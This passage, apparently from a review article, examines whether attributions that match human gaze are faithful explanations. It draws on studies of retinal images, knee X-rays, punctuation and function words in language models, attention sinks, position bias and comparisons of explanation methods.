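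People can describe part of the cue. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that predicted sex in young adults with an AUROC of about 0.78 from measurements such as the paths of blood vessels, the colour of the retina and the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Women's discs tended to be more oval. That work used only 111 photographs, so it does not show that the rest of the networks' advantage comes from features people cannot describe.

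People can also learn to see some of these features. In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance or than 31 people without expertise. The ophthalmologists did much better after the researchers taught them to recognize features that the team had discovered with a neural network's help. Whether people can see a feature therefore depends on what they know at the time. The study's summary does not address whether the training also changed where the ophthalmologists looked. If it did, the same accurate map could score badly against their gaze before the training and better afterwards.

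As Korot and colleagues stress, predicting sex has no clinical use, since doctors already know it. The feature is valid for predicting sex but might be a shortcut in another task. If most patients with a disease in a training set were men, a diagnostic network could learn to detect male eyes, and would then fail in a clinic where the disease was equally common in women.

### Pain from knee X-rays

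Knee arthritis is a case closer to clinical practice. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays, but the grades explain little of the pain that patients feel. Researchers in the United States instead trained a network to predict the patient's own pain score, using 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295. Pain is subjective, but the network is meant to predict what the patient reports, and that report does not depend on a doctor's judgement of the image.

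The network's predictions accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the standard grade. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same standard grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network prediction, so the standard grade accounted for 9 per cent of the gap and the network for 43 per cent.

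The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it had not simply learned to recognize patients' race. The researchers found no sign that it relied on marks or other artefacts in the images, or on a peculiarity of one recruitment site. The standard grade and other features that radiologists commonly record explained only 73 per cent of the variation in its predictions, so the predictions seem to reflect something in the knee that those features do not capture. The researchers could not determine what it was.

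The unknown features appear to be valid for predicting pain in patients like these, but it is unclear whether they should be used to decide who has surgery. By the network's measure of severity, 22 per cent of Black patients' knees would have been candidates for a knee replacement, compared with 11 per cent by the standard grade. Nobody tested whether the additional patients would benefit. The training and test patients also came from the same study, so the results could differ in independent populations.

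### Where a model looks and what it uses

An attribution shows only where a feature is, so a network that recognizes a goldfish by its outline can have the same map and gaze score as one that uses an invisible texture in the same pixels. But if a website compresses the photograph and removes the fine texture, the first network still recognizes the fish and the second may not.

The retinal networks show how easily this could happen. Korot and colleagues' maps highlighted the optic disc and the main blood vessels, and the results for diseased eyes suggested that the fovea mattered too. Specialists know these structures well and require them to be visible before they will assess a photograph. An ophthalmologist's gaze might well match such a map, yet the ophthalmologist could not give the network's answer. A high score would suggest that the network uses the same information as a doctor, when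 it is using something in those structures that the doctor has never noticed.

Researchers may also use a map to guess at the feature. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict sex from retinal images of people with diabetic eye disease. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar control, and the better network reached an AUROC of 0.75. The maps highlighted the macula (the area around the fovea) in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggested from this that women may be at greater risk of swelling in the macula and men of abnormal vessel growth. They present this only as a hypothesis, because the maps cannot show whether the networks responded to such damage or to something else in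 the same places.

The relabelling experiment offers a more extreme case. Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a network would, for example, answer "cat" for a picture of a bird. If the changes that decide the answer lie on the bird's body, a faithful map would highlight the body, which is also where people look. The map would then score high on gaze agreement, even though no viewer would answer "cat".

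In all these cases the model relies on a non-human feature, but the score does not penalize it. Neither the medical studies nor the experiments on non-robust features compared a network's map with a record of gaze, so they do not show how often valid features lie outside the areas where people look.

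## Whether language models rely correctly on punctuation, function words and position

Text allows a more direct test than images of whether models use valid features that people don't look at, because each word and punctuation mark has its own place in the input. Readers skip many words and spend longest on long, rare ones, so punctuation marks and function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "and") probably have little recorded gaze.

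Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In left-to-right models such as GPT-2 and Llama, this vector can contain information from all earlier tokens but none from later ones. A comma's vector may therefore affect the model's output because of the comma itself or because of information it contains from the words before it.

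### How much earlier text a token stores

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token. They took the token's vectors from every layer and combined them into one vector *e*. They then trained a second copy of the model to reproduce the preceding text from *e* alone. The score for token *i* is

$$C_i=-\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

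where *w*₁ to *w*<sub>*i*−1</sub> are the tokens before it. A low score means that the copy gave the true text a high probability, so the token's vectors contained a lot of information about it.

Determiners (such as "the" and "this") and punctuation had the lowest scores on Wikipedia passages in all the models tested, which came from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Nouns were among the highest-scoring tokens. One possible reason is that the vector at each token is also used to predict the next token. Thousands of nouns could follow "the", and the earlier text helps narrow them down.

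In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found something similar for periods in seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained a decoder to rebuild a sentence from the vector of its final period. The decoder rebuilt simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" without error, and typically reproduced more than half of the complicated ones word for word.

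These results show what information a token's vectors contain, but not whether the model uses it. McCoy and colleagues point out that this experiment tested the new decoder's behaviour, not the language model's. To establish whether the model uses the information, researchers need to change the tokens or their vectors and check whether the model's answers change.

### Removing punctuation and function words

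Razzhigaev and colleagues also removed tokens from the input of four small language models and retested them. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. "Stopwords" are common words, mostly function words, that text-processing software often discards. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B was:

| What the researchers removed | MMLU | BABILong |
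|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.430 | 0.388 |
| Articles ("a", "an", "the") | 0.415 | 0.389 |
| Punctuation | 0.419 | 0.359 |
| Stopwords | 0.365 | 0.331 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 0.351 | 0.307 |
| Only what GPT-4o considered safe to remove | 0.403 | 0.360 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 0.25. Removing stopwords reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about a third, and removing punctuation reduced it by about 6 per cent. Punctuation mattered more in the long texts of BABILong. Across the four models, removing it lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 5.1 percentage points on BABILong and by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU.

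Removing articles did not change Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BABILong, although determiners were among the tokens that stored the most context. Either the model made little use of what the articles stored, or it stored the same information elsewhere when they were removed.

The drops in accuracy are hard to interpret because the remaining text is unnatural, as in other deletion tests. Removing stopwords can also change the meaning, since many standard lists include "not". The researchers tried to avoid this by asking GPT-4o to remove only stopwords and punctuation that did not affect the meaning, and accuracy still fell. But on BABILong, two of the four models did slightly worse after this selective removal than after all stopwords and punctuation were removed. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.308 after selective removal and 0.322 after full removal. The loss therefore did not depend only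 on how much text was removed, and GPT-4o may have altered the long texts in other ways.

A model that has never seen function words does not have this problem. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text that they had altered in different ways. They then tested whether each model preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair, after altering the test sentences in the same way and excluding pairs that turned on a function word:

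| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 72.7% |
| Function words in their usual places but chosen at random | 67.0% |
| No function words | 60.7% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The model trained without function words was tested on the same kind of text it was trained on, so its low score is good evidence that function words help a model learn sentence structure. The middle row suggests that both their identity and their position help. The same study found that in a typical language, 95 per cent of function words stand at the edge of a phrase, compared with 58 per cent of content words, so function words are a valid cue to phrase boundaries well beyond English.

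The researchers also tested a model trained on ordinary text by either deleting function words or keeping them in place and blocking all attention to and from them. Deletion lowered accuracy more. Part of that drop therefore comes from shifting the positions of the other words, and a deletion test would wrongly attribute it to the importance of the deleted words.

Function words seem to matter less for labeling whole documents. In *Stop Removing Stopwords*, Dickinson (2026) trained simple word-count classifiers to predict whether a US Supreme Court decision was liberal or conservative, and whether it rested on constitutional law. Each classifier was retrained from scratch after words were removed, so it was not tested on a kind of input it had never seen. Removing standard lists of stopwords lowered the score in all 12 tests, but the tests were not fully independent because they shared data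 and words. Removing a list tailored to each task made no detectable difference.

A function word can be decisive in a particular phrase. Dickinson notes that the US Constitution has both a Privileges *and* Immunities Clause and a Privileges *or* Immunities Clause. A classifier that distinguishes them by "and" and "or" uses a valid feature, even if a reader who recognizes the phrase never fixates on that word.

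### A token can store evidence without being evidence

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that language models collect the sentiment of a phrase at the comma or period that follows it. They identified a direction in a model's vector space that separates positive from negative text, then removed it from the vectors and measured how much this harmed the model's performance.

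The test used one-sentence film reviews that contained a comma and that the model Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Removing random directions at every token had almost no effect. In a separate test, replacing each comma's whole vector with the average vector for commas lowered accuracy by 19 points.

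They also used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict whether one of them would feel excited or nervous about an invitation. The researchers replaced stored information with information from a story with the opposite preferences, and recorded how far this reduced the model's preference for the right answer:

| What the researchers replaced | Reduction |
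|---|---|
| The phrase and its comma | 75% |
| The phrase only | 38% |
| The comma only | 37% |

The comma's vector was about as important as the words themselves. However, the researchers had fixed the attention weights, so the model could not compensate by attending elsewhere, and the result may overstate how much it needs the commas in normal use. In a version with periods, the model relied more on the period as the distance from the phrase grew. Replacing the period had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrase when there was no extra text after the phrase, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 irrelevant tokens in between.

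None of this makes a comma a sign of good or bad sentiment. A simplified model shows the difference. Suppose that a review contains "dreadful" followed by a comma, and that the vector for "dreadful" carries a sentiment of −1. The comma's vector copies this value, and the output is the average of the two:

| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| Replace "dreadful" with a neutral word | 0 |
| Replace the comma with a dash that copies the same value | −1 |
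| Erase the value stored at the comma | −0.5 |

A faithful explanation should give "dreadful" all the credit and the comma none if it describes how the output depends on the input, but it should divide the credit equally between them if it describes how the output depends on the model's internal state after the copying.

The distinction matters because many attribution methods take importance values from inside the network and display them over the input words. In this example, half the weight would fall on the comma, which would lower the gaze score. The low score would point to a real fault, because the map would mislead a user who took it to show which words influenced the verdict. By contrast, the exclamation mark in the earlier film review example was itself evidence, and replacing it would have changed the output.

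### How the dependence varies between models

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs the vectors stored at periods and question marks, and whether these vectors alone are enough. They trained small versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. All three models answered at least 93 per cent correctly.

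The researchers then set vectors to zero in one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as necessary in a layer if accuracy collapsed when they erased only the punctuation vectors, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they erased all the others. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. In Gemma, it was sufficient but not necessary in three layers.

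In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. This may be due to its position, since it is also the last token in the example. If the model reads its answer from the last position, the relevant information has to reach that position whatever the token is. Ending the prompts with an ordinary word would show whether the question mark itself matters.

Setting vectors to zero also creates unnatural conditions inside the network. In layer 4, GPT-2 did badly when the researchers erased only the periods, but well when they erased everything except the question mark, including the periods. The periods therefore can't have held anything in that layer that the model still needed. The researchers suggest that the other tokens diluted the information in the question mark, and accuracy fell gradually as they restored more of those tokens. So a sharp drop in accuracy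 after erasing a token does not prove that the token held irreplaceable information.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the vector at the first period with the one from a different prompt, rather than with zeros, and then asked about the content of that other prompt. If the period stores the content of its sentence, the model should answer as if it had read the other sentence. In DeepSeek, the share of such answers rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent at layer 4 and then fell. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while the swap had little effect on Gemma. This is better evidence that the periods in two of the models carried the content of their sentences for a few layers. An attribution that highlights periods could therefore be accurate for one model and wrong for another, but a gaze score would penalize it in both cases.

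### Attention without influence

Attributions based on attention weights often favour punctuation. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) analysed BERT, a language model that reads in both directions, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator markers that BERT's input format adds at the end of each text. A typical passage had 128 tokens, including two separators, so an even spread would have given the separators 1/64 of the attention. In the deeper layers, many attention heads (the parallel attention mechanisms within a layer) focused on periods and commas.

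Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to the separators may do nothing. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head still has to attend to something when its function doesn't apply to a given word. For example, one head linked the objects of verbs to their verbs, but for words other than nouns it mostly attended to the separator. They also calculated how much BERT's output would change if the attention weights changed slightly. From layer 5 on, changing attention to the separator had very little effect.

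That calculation supports the idea for separators, but the case for periods and commas needs separate evidence. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, provided some by measuring what each token contributes. An attention head's output for token *i* is

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where α<sub>*ij*</sub> is the attention weight on token *j*, and *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is the vector that token *j* passes on. The size of the contribution is therefore ‖α<sub>*ij*</sub> *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*)‖, the weight times the length of that vector. To take invented numbers, a comma with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06. The word "dreadful", with a weight of only 0.1 but a vector of length 2, contributes 0.2.

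In BERT, periods and commas had large attention weights but generally small contributions. Tokens with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors, which partly cancelled the effect of the weights. This cancellation was weaker for periods and commas, where the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.25, than for separators, where it was −0.69. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words, because the vectors it passes on are shorter for more frequent words.

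These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Tigges and colleagues, because the two sets of findings concern different kinds of model. In a left-to-right model, the punctuation mark that ends a clause is the first position where information about the whole clause is available. BERT can draw on the whole text at every word, so collecting information at punctuation may be less necessary.

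An explanation based on raw attention could give most of the weight to separators and punctuation. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examined versions of BERT trained for particular tasks, which predict from a marker at the start of the text. In the output layer, this marker attended most to the separator in most tasks, and to punctuation in the other three. A gaze score would penalize such an explanation unless researchers exclude these tokens, as some gaze comparisons exclude the markers at sentence boundaries. The penalty would be justified if the tokens contributed nothing to the prediction.

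Attention weights alone cannot show whether a language model relies correctly on punctuation, function words or position. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two mechanisms behind the same pattern of concentrated attention in image Transformers. Some heavily attended tokens passed on almost nothing, which let the attention head do nothing. Others passed the same information to many other tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports the first mechanism in models that process images and text. At the layer where the effect was strongest, a few image tokens received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the attention output. Removing them mostly left the models' output unchanged, except in Gemma-4.

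An explanation that highlights a token is faithful only if changing that token changes the output, but the result also depends on how the token is changed. When Fesser and colleagues erased what a do-nothing token passed on, the network hardly reacted. When they blocked attention to the same token, the network was disrupted, presumably because the attention had to go somewhere else. Deleting a token from the input also redirects attention, so a drop in a deletion test can make a token that supplies no information look important.

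### Valid and fragile uses of position

Models can also use the position of a piece of text, regardless of what it contains. News reporters usually put the main facts in the first few sentences, so a model that summarizes news is right to give these sentences extra weight. This works for new articles as long as reporters follow the convention, but it would fail on a short story or on a court judgment that gives its ruling at the end.

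Position is a less reliable cue if its usefulness comes from how researchers collected the data. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021) compared two collections of questions with passages that answer them. In MS MARCO, the answers tend to come early, possibly because the annotators, who received a question and ten candidate passages, preferred passages that gave the answer near the start. In SQuAD 2.0, the annotators wrote questions about a given passage, and the answers are spread more evenly. A model that learned from MS MARCO to favour early text would have an advantage on new MS MARCO questions but much less of one on SQuAD, although the task is the same.

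*Look at the First Sentence* (2020) deliberately produced an extreme version of this bias. The researchers kept only the 28,263 SQuAD training questions, out of 87,599, whose answer was in the first sentence of the passage. Models trained on these questions learned to rely on that position. XLNet, which encodes how far apart words are instead of their absolute positions, was somewhat less affected. About a third of the answers in the full collection are in the first sentence, so ordinary training would encourage this shortcut much less.

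A gaze score is unlikely to detect that a model picks its answer from the first sentence merely because that sentence comes first. People usually start reading at the beginning, as they seemed to do in the webcam study by Brandl and colleagues, so the first sentence gets plenty of gaze. A faithful attribution for such a model may therefore highlight words that people read, and could score well.

An attribution map has no score for position, so a model that understood the first sentence and one that always picks its answer from the first sentence could produce the same map. Moving that sentence to the end of the passage would help distinguish them, because only the model that understood it should still find the answer.

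### A cue that is both useful and brittle

A dependency parser analyzes a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on, such as an object to its verb. Commas often separate clauses and periods end sentences, so punctuation is valuable evidence for this task. In *Nightmare at test time*, Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018) tested parsers on text with missing or wrong punctuation. They cite earlier research showing that such changes have little effect on human reading.

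They tested five parsers on newspaper sentences and compared them with a version of the most accurate one, UUParser, that ignored periods and commas in training and use. The scores show the share of words for which each version found both the right link and the right type of link:

| Test sentences | Standard UUParser | Version that ignores punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Original punctuation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
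| No punctuation | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| Extra commas and dots, each with a 5% chance at every word | 85.1% | 89.8% |

Removing punctuation increased the standard parser's errors by 60 per cent, from 8.2 to 13.1 per 100 words, according to the scores in the paper's results table, although the paper's text gives the increase as 67 per cent. The errors of the other four parsers rose by 37 to 50 per cent.

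Using punctuation improved this parser's accuracy by 2 points on edited text, so it was a valid feature there. But the parser relied on it too heavily to parse well without it. By these figures, the version that ignores punctuation would be the better choice if more than about 41 per cent of sentences had no punctuation.

The differences were smaller on real informal writing than in the artificial tests. The researchers tried both versions on four sets of online text, including user reviews and Twitter posts. The version that ignores punctuation did better on three, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and worse on the fourth, by 0.6. On the Twitter posts, two of the other standard parsers beat both versions.

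An attribution that left out the commas in a newspaper sentence would probably get a higher gaze score, but a developer would not learn from it that the standard parser might fail on text messages.

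## How existing explanation methods rank on gaze agreement and on faithfulness

Scoring by gaze agreement tends to rank the wrong explanation methods highest only if the methods that best match human gaze also tend to be less faithful. Few studies measure both gaze agreement and faithfulness on the same model. The most direct comparison covers seven methods on one image classifier, and the evidence from text is less direct.

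### Seven methods on one image classifier

Xu-Darme and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from the SALICON collection and used seven methods to explain its answers for 50 test photographs. Four use gradients: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients as the picture fades in from black), SmoothGrads (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture) and guided backpropagation. The other three, Grad-CAM, FEM and ML-FEM, draw coarser maps from the patterns the network's internal layers detect. The researchers also scored their dummy explanation, the blob in the centre of every picture.

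| Method | Pearson correlation with human maps | SIM with human maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-FEM | 0.57 | 0.54 | 13.1 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrads | 0.39 | 0.47 | 3.8 | 0.45 |
| Central blob | 0.35 | 0.33 | 15.9 | 0.14 |
| FEM | 0.31 | 0.39 | 14.2 | 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.28 | 0.37 | 13.9 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.24 | 0.40 | 6.1 | 0.59 |
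| Plain gradients | 0.20 | 0.39 | 5.8 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.38 | 5.2 | 0.76 |

For Average Increase, the researchers multiply the photograph by the map, which darkens the areas the map marks as unimportant, and count how often the network's output rises. (The paper gives Grad-CAM's figure as 0.047, but the standard deviation next to it and the paper's rank correlations only fit 0.47.) Most of the correctness metrics favoured plain and integrated gradients, the two methods with the lowest Pearson correlations. The blob had a higher Pearson correlation than five of the seven real methods but came last on SIM.

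With the dummy excluded, the ranking by Pearson correlation was almost the reverse of the ranking by Average Increase, with a Spearman coefficient of −0.86. The coefficient was −0.79 for Average Drop, which measures how far the output falls under the same darkening. For the other four correctness metrics, including deletion, the coefficients were between −0.29 and −0.39, and none was significant. With SIM as the gaze measure, none of the six coefficients was significant, and the one for deletion was slightly positive.

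This is weak evidence that methods that agree more with gaze tend to be less faithful. Only seven methods were compared, and neither of the strong results would remain significant after a standard correction for the 12 comparisons between gaze measures and correctness metrics.

The two metrics behind those results also have a known flaw, which is that they can favor maps that leave most of the photograph intact. A map that highlights everything except one corner got a perfect Average Drop. The same effect may explain why the network's output held up better with the gradient methods. Their darkened photographs lay at an average distance of 27,000 to 31,000 from the originals, compared with 44,000 to 52,000 for Grad-CAM, FEM and ML-FEM.

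The human "gaze" maps in *SALICON* come from mouse movements. People moved a cursor over a picture that was sharp only near the cursor, and they had no task beyond looking. The maps therefore show which parts of a photograph people wanted to see clearly, which may differ from the parts they need to classify it.

FEM and ML-FEM also each produce one map per image, regardless of the class being explained, so the method with the highest gaze agreement cannot show why the network chose one class over another.

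### Smoothness and the centre of the picture

The table suggests that differences in map smoothness could explain the negative correlations, without involving features that people do not look at. Grad-CAM, FEM and ML-FEM produce smooth maps and did badly on deletion, while the gradient methods produce grainy maps and did well. The correlations come mainly from this difference between the groups. Within each group, the method that best matched the human maps also had the best deletion score (ML-FEM for the smooth maps and SmoothGrads for the grainy ones).

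Human maps are smooth because researchers blur them, and a grainy attribution correlates poorly with a smooth map even if both favour the same regions. Suppose that an attribution consists of a smooth part, which has a correlation of ρ with the human map, and a fine-grained part that is unrelated to it. If *v* is the variance of the fine part divided by that of the smooth part, the overall correlation is

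$$r=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

When ρ is 0.4 and *v* is 3, the correlation is 0.20. If the fine part is random noise, averaging ten independent copies cuts *v* to 0.3 and raises the correlation to 0.35, even though the attribution still favours the same regions. The measured correlation rose from 0.20 for plain gradients to 0.39 for SmoothGrads.

But the fine part may not be noise. The invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied can also make a network sensitive to details that look like grain, and smoothing would hide that sensitivity. The SmoothGrads results fit both explanations. Smoothing improved the deletion score from 5.8 to 3.8, which is expected if it removes noise, but it also lowered Average Increase from 0.78 to 0.45, which could happen if it removes something the network uses. A separate test would be needed to tell whether the network depends on the fine part.

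Deletion scores also depend on how grainy a map is. Wang and Wang found that scattered holes can disrupt a network more than one solid patch, even if the pixels are chosen at random. The deletion test removes scattered pixels when a map is grainy and a patch when it is smooth, so some of the gradient methods' advantage may come from the graininess of their maps rather than from finding the pixels the network relies on.

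Position is another confound. *Saliency for free* (2021) notes that most collections of human maps have a centre bias, and that several programs for predicting fixations exploit it. An attribution can share this bias because photographers put their subject in the middle, or because of how the method works. To see how much agreement remains, a researcher can calculate a partial correlation. If *r*<sub>ag</sub> is the correlation between attribution and gaze, and *r*<sub>ac</sub> and *r*<sub>gc</sub> are their correlations with a central blob, then

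$$r_{ag\cdot c}=\frac{r_{ag}-r_{ac}\,r_{gc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{gc}^2)}}$$

For a photograph with the average values for Grad-CAM and the blob, *r*<sub>ag</sub> is 0.28 and *r*<sub>gc</sub> is 0.35. If the Grad-CAM map had a correlation of 0.8 with the blob, the partial correlation would be zero, and the centre would account for all of the agreement. If it had a correlation of 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.13. Xu-Darme and colleagues did not report how closely the real maps resembled the blob.

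Explanation maps sometimes agree with human gaze more than centre bias can explain. *Bridging the Gap Between Saliency Prediction and Image Quality Assessment* (2024) applied a method related to Grad-CAM to models that rate photograph quality. After some smoothing, the resulting maps predicted the SALICON maps better than a central blob fitted to the average viewer. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) compared explanation maps for chest X-rays with eye tracking from five radiologists. After controlling for centre bias, it found that some explanation maps were as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze was.

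In the X-ray study, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists' gaze better when the researchers gave the maps for all possible findings equal weight. This makes sense, because a radiologist has to check the whole film for every kind of abnormality. But that average does not explain any one of the model's diagnoses, so a researcher who chose this setting for its gaze score would get a less specific explanation.

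Smoothness and centring could therefore produce the pattern that Xu-Darme and colleagues found even if the classifier used only features that people look at. The result would then be weak evidence about non-human features, but gaze scores would still have a problem. They would rank methods by the shape and position of their maps, which a designer can change without making an explanation more accurate. Control maps reveal this problem. *READ* (2026), a study of attributions for video models, includes central and random maps as controls. It also checks whether each real method's map changes with the model's weights and with the class being explained, whereas the control maps are fixed by design.

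### Using human maps as explanations

Researchers can also test the faithfulness of a human gaze map by treating it as an attribution. If the model does not depend on the regions people look at, the map should score poorly.

*GLIMPSE* (2025) ran this test on vision-language models, and human attention maps scored better than Grad-CAM and the model's raw attention weights. With up to 30 per cent of the patches restored, the insertion score was 0.50 for human attention and 0.25 for each of the other two. The deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.59 for human attention, 0.72 for raw attention and 0.78 for Grad-CAM. Human maps also led at 5 and 15 per cent. Liu and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with eye movements and image models.

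The human map contains no information about the model, so it can't be an explanation of it. It scored well because the models depended heavily on the same regions as people. In such cases a more humanlike attribution is probably more faithful, and gaze agreement would have been a useful guide for researchers. Grad-CAM and raw attention are also weak baselines, so the result doesn't show that human maps outperform a good attribution.

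Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested people and a network on the same masked pictures. They reused the 60 photographs from Müller's 2023 study of human maps and blacked out all but 5 per cent of each. One of four sources determined which part stayed visible: deliberate gaze from the 2023 study, drawn outlines from the same study, Grad-CAM, or XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over connected regions. In the first experiment, 24 people judged whether each fragment matched a label. A ResNet-152, the network that Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining, had to choose among 365 types of scene.

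| Source of the visible part | People's error rate | Network: correct class among its top five |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 6.0% | 13% |
| Drawn outline | 7.1% | 32% |
| Grad-CAM | 9.5% | 15% |
| XRAI | 13.2% | 17% |

People did about equally well with gaze and outlines. The network did best with outlines, less well with either explanation of its own decisions, and worst with gaze. The gap between outlines and gaze was widest for lighthouses and windmills, where the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 80 per cent of the outlined fragments and 35 per cent of the gaze fragments.

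The two human sources covered largely the same content, so the result does not show that the network needed something people do not look at. The researchers suspect the shape of the fragments instead. Gaze produced scattered blobs with sharp edges, which people can ignore but a network trained on whole photographs may not. The researchers suggest repeating the test with soft edges, or with machine maps broken up in the same way, but have not done so. For now, the study is better evidence about the effect of the masks than about which features the network uses.

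The results also depended on how much of the image was visible. With 5 per cent visible, the network got no indoor scene right with any mask. With more than 30 per cent visible, its top-five accuracy on indoor scenes reached 90 per cent with XRAI, the highest of all the mask sources, although people had found XRAI's small fragments of the same scenes the hardest to recognize. A study that tested only one size could have ranked the methods differently depending on the size it chose.

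### Reading times and a text classifier

The closest equivalent for text is the 2022 study by Brandl and colleagues. Its gaze data came from 12 people who read film reviews to judge their sentiment, and Wikipedia sentences to identify relations such as a person's employer. The researchers compared total reading times with importance scores, including attention flow scores from BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Attention flow treats attention weights as pipes of limited capacity and calculates how much can flow through the layers from each word. The researchers also used LRP to explain two small networks they trained from scratch, one convolutional and one built on attention.

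On film reviews, attention flow matched reading times clearly better than the LRP scores did. Two sources not trained on sentiment matched them better still. They were the E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements in reading, and a list of word frequencies that scores rare words higher than common ones. Like the central blob for photographs, the frequency list can score high on gaze agreement without any information about the classifier.

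Agreement also depended little on the readers' task. On 48 sentences that people read both normally and while looking for relations, BERT's attention flow correlated at 0.69 with gaze from normal reading and 0.62 with gaze from the relation search. The two sets of gaze data correlated at 0.72 with each other.

The researchers then tested how quickly each ranking restored the answer of a BERT classifier trained for the task. They fed it the highest-ranked words first and recorded the probability of the correct label as they added more. The LRP scores did best on both tasks, better than any Transformer's attention flow. Human gaze did about as well as the E-Z Reader on film reviews and came right after the LRP scores on the Wikipedia sentences.

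So on film reviews, ranking by gaze agreement would put attention flow ahead of LRP, and the test on BERT would reverse the order. But the LRP scores explained the small networks, not BERT. The test shows that words that mattered to one sentiment classifier also mattered to another, but it does not show that LRP described the small networks faithfully or that a faithful explanation of BERT would have agreed poorly with gaze.

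The words behind the difference were also ones that people consider important. On film reviews, the convolutional network's top-ranked words included more adjectives, while the other sources tended to rank nouns first. Any reader would agree that an adjective like "dreadful" matters in a review, but gaze undervalued such words because readers also have to spend time on names and nouns to follow the sentence. This is evidence against gaze as a standard of importance, but it doesn't show a model using features that people overlook.

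Brandl and colleagues point to another difference between the methods, the concentration of their scores. They measured it with entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is word *i*'s share of the total. An even spread over *k* words has an entropy of log₂ *k*. On film reviews, human reading time had an average entropy of 3.44 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 11 words. BERT's attention flow had 3.57 bits, or about 12 words. The LRP scores had 2.93 bits for the convolutional network and 2.16 for the attention network, or about eight and four to five words. The researchers suggest that the concentrated scores did well because a few very relevant words came first.

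Concentration alone cannot produce that advantage, because the test uses only the order of the words. Squaring every score would make the scores more concentrated without changing the order. The mismatch more likely arises because the two measures depend on different parts of the ranking. Spearman's coefficient counts all words equally, while restoring an answer depends mostly on the few ranked highest.

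Suppose a classifier's answer for a six-word review depends only on "dreadful", which is also the word that readers look at longest. One method ranks "dreadful" first and puts the five irrelevant words in the reverse of the gaze order. Its Spearman correlation with gaze is −0.14, although its top word alone restores the classifier's answer. Another method ranks "dreadful" third and keeps the other words in the gaze order. Its correlation is 0.83, but it needs its top three words to restore the answer. Gaze agreement therefore favours the less faithful explanation, even though the classifier relies on the word that readers look at longest.

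Gaze may still contain information that other human standards lack. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (2022) found that reading times, annotators' marks and model-based scores differed substantially for the same text. Yet some words that the annotators had not marked stood out in both the reading times and the model scores.

### Preparing text for comparison

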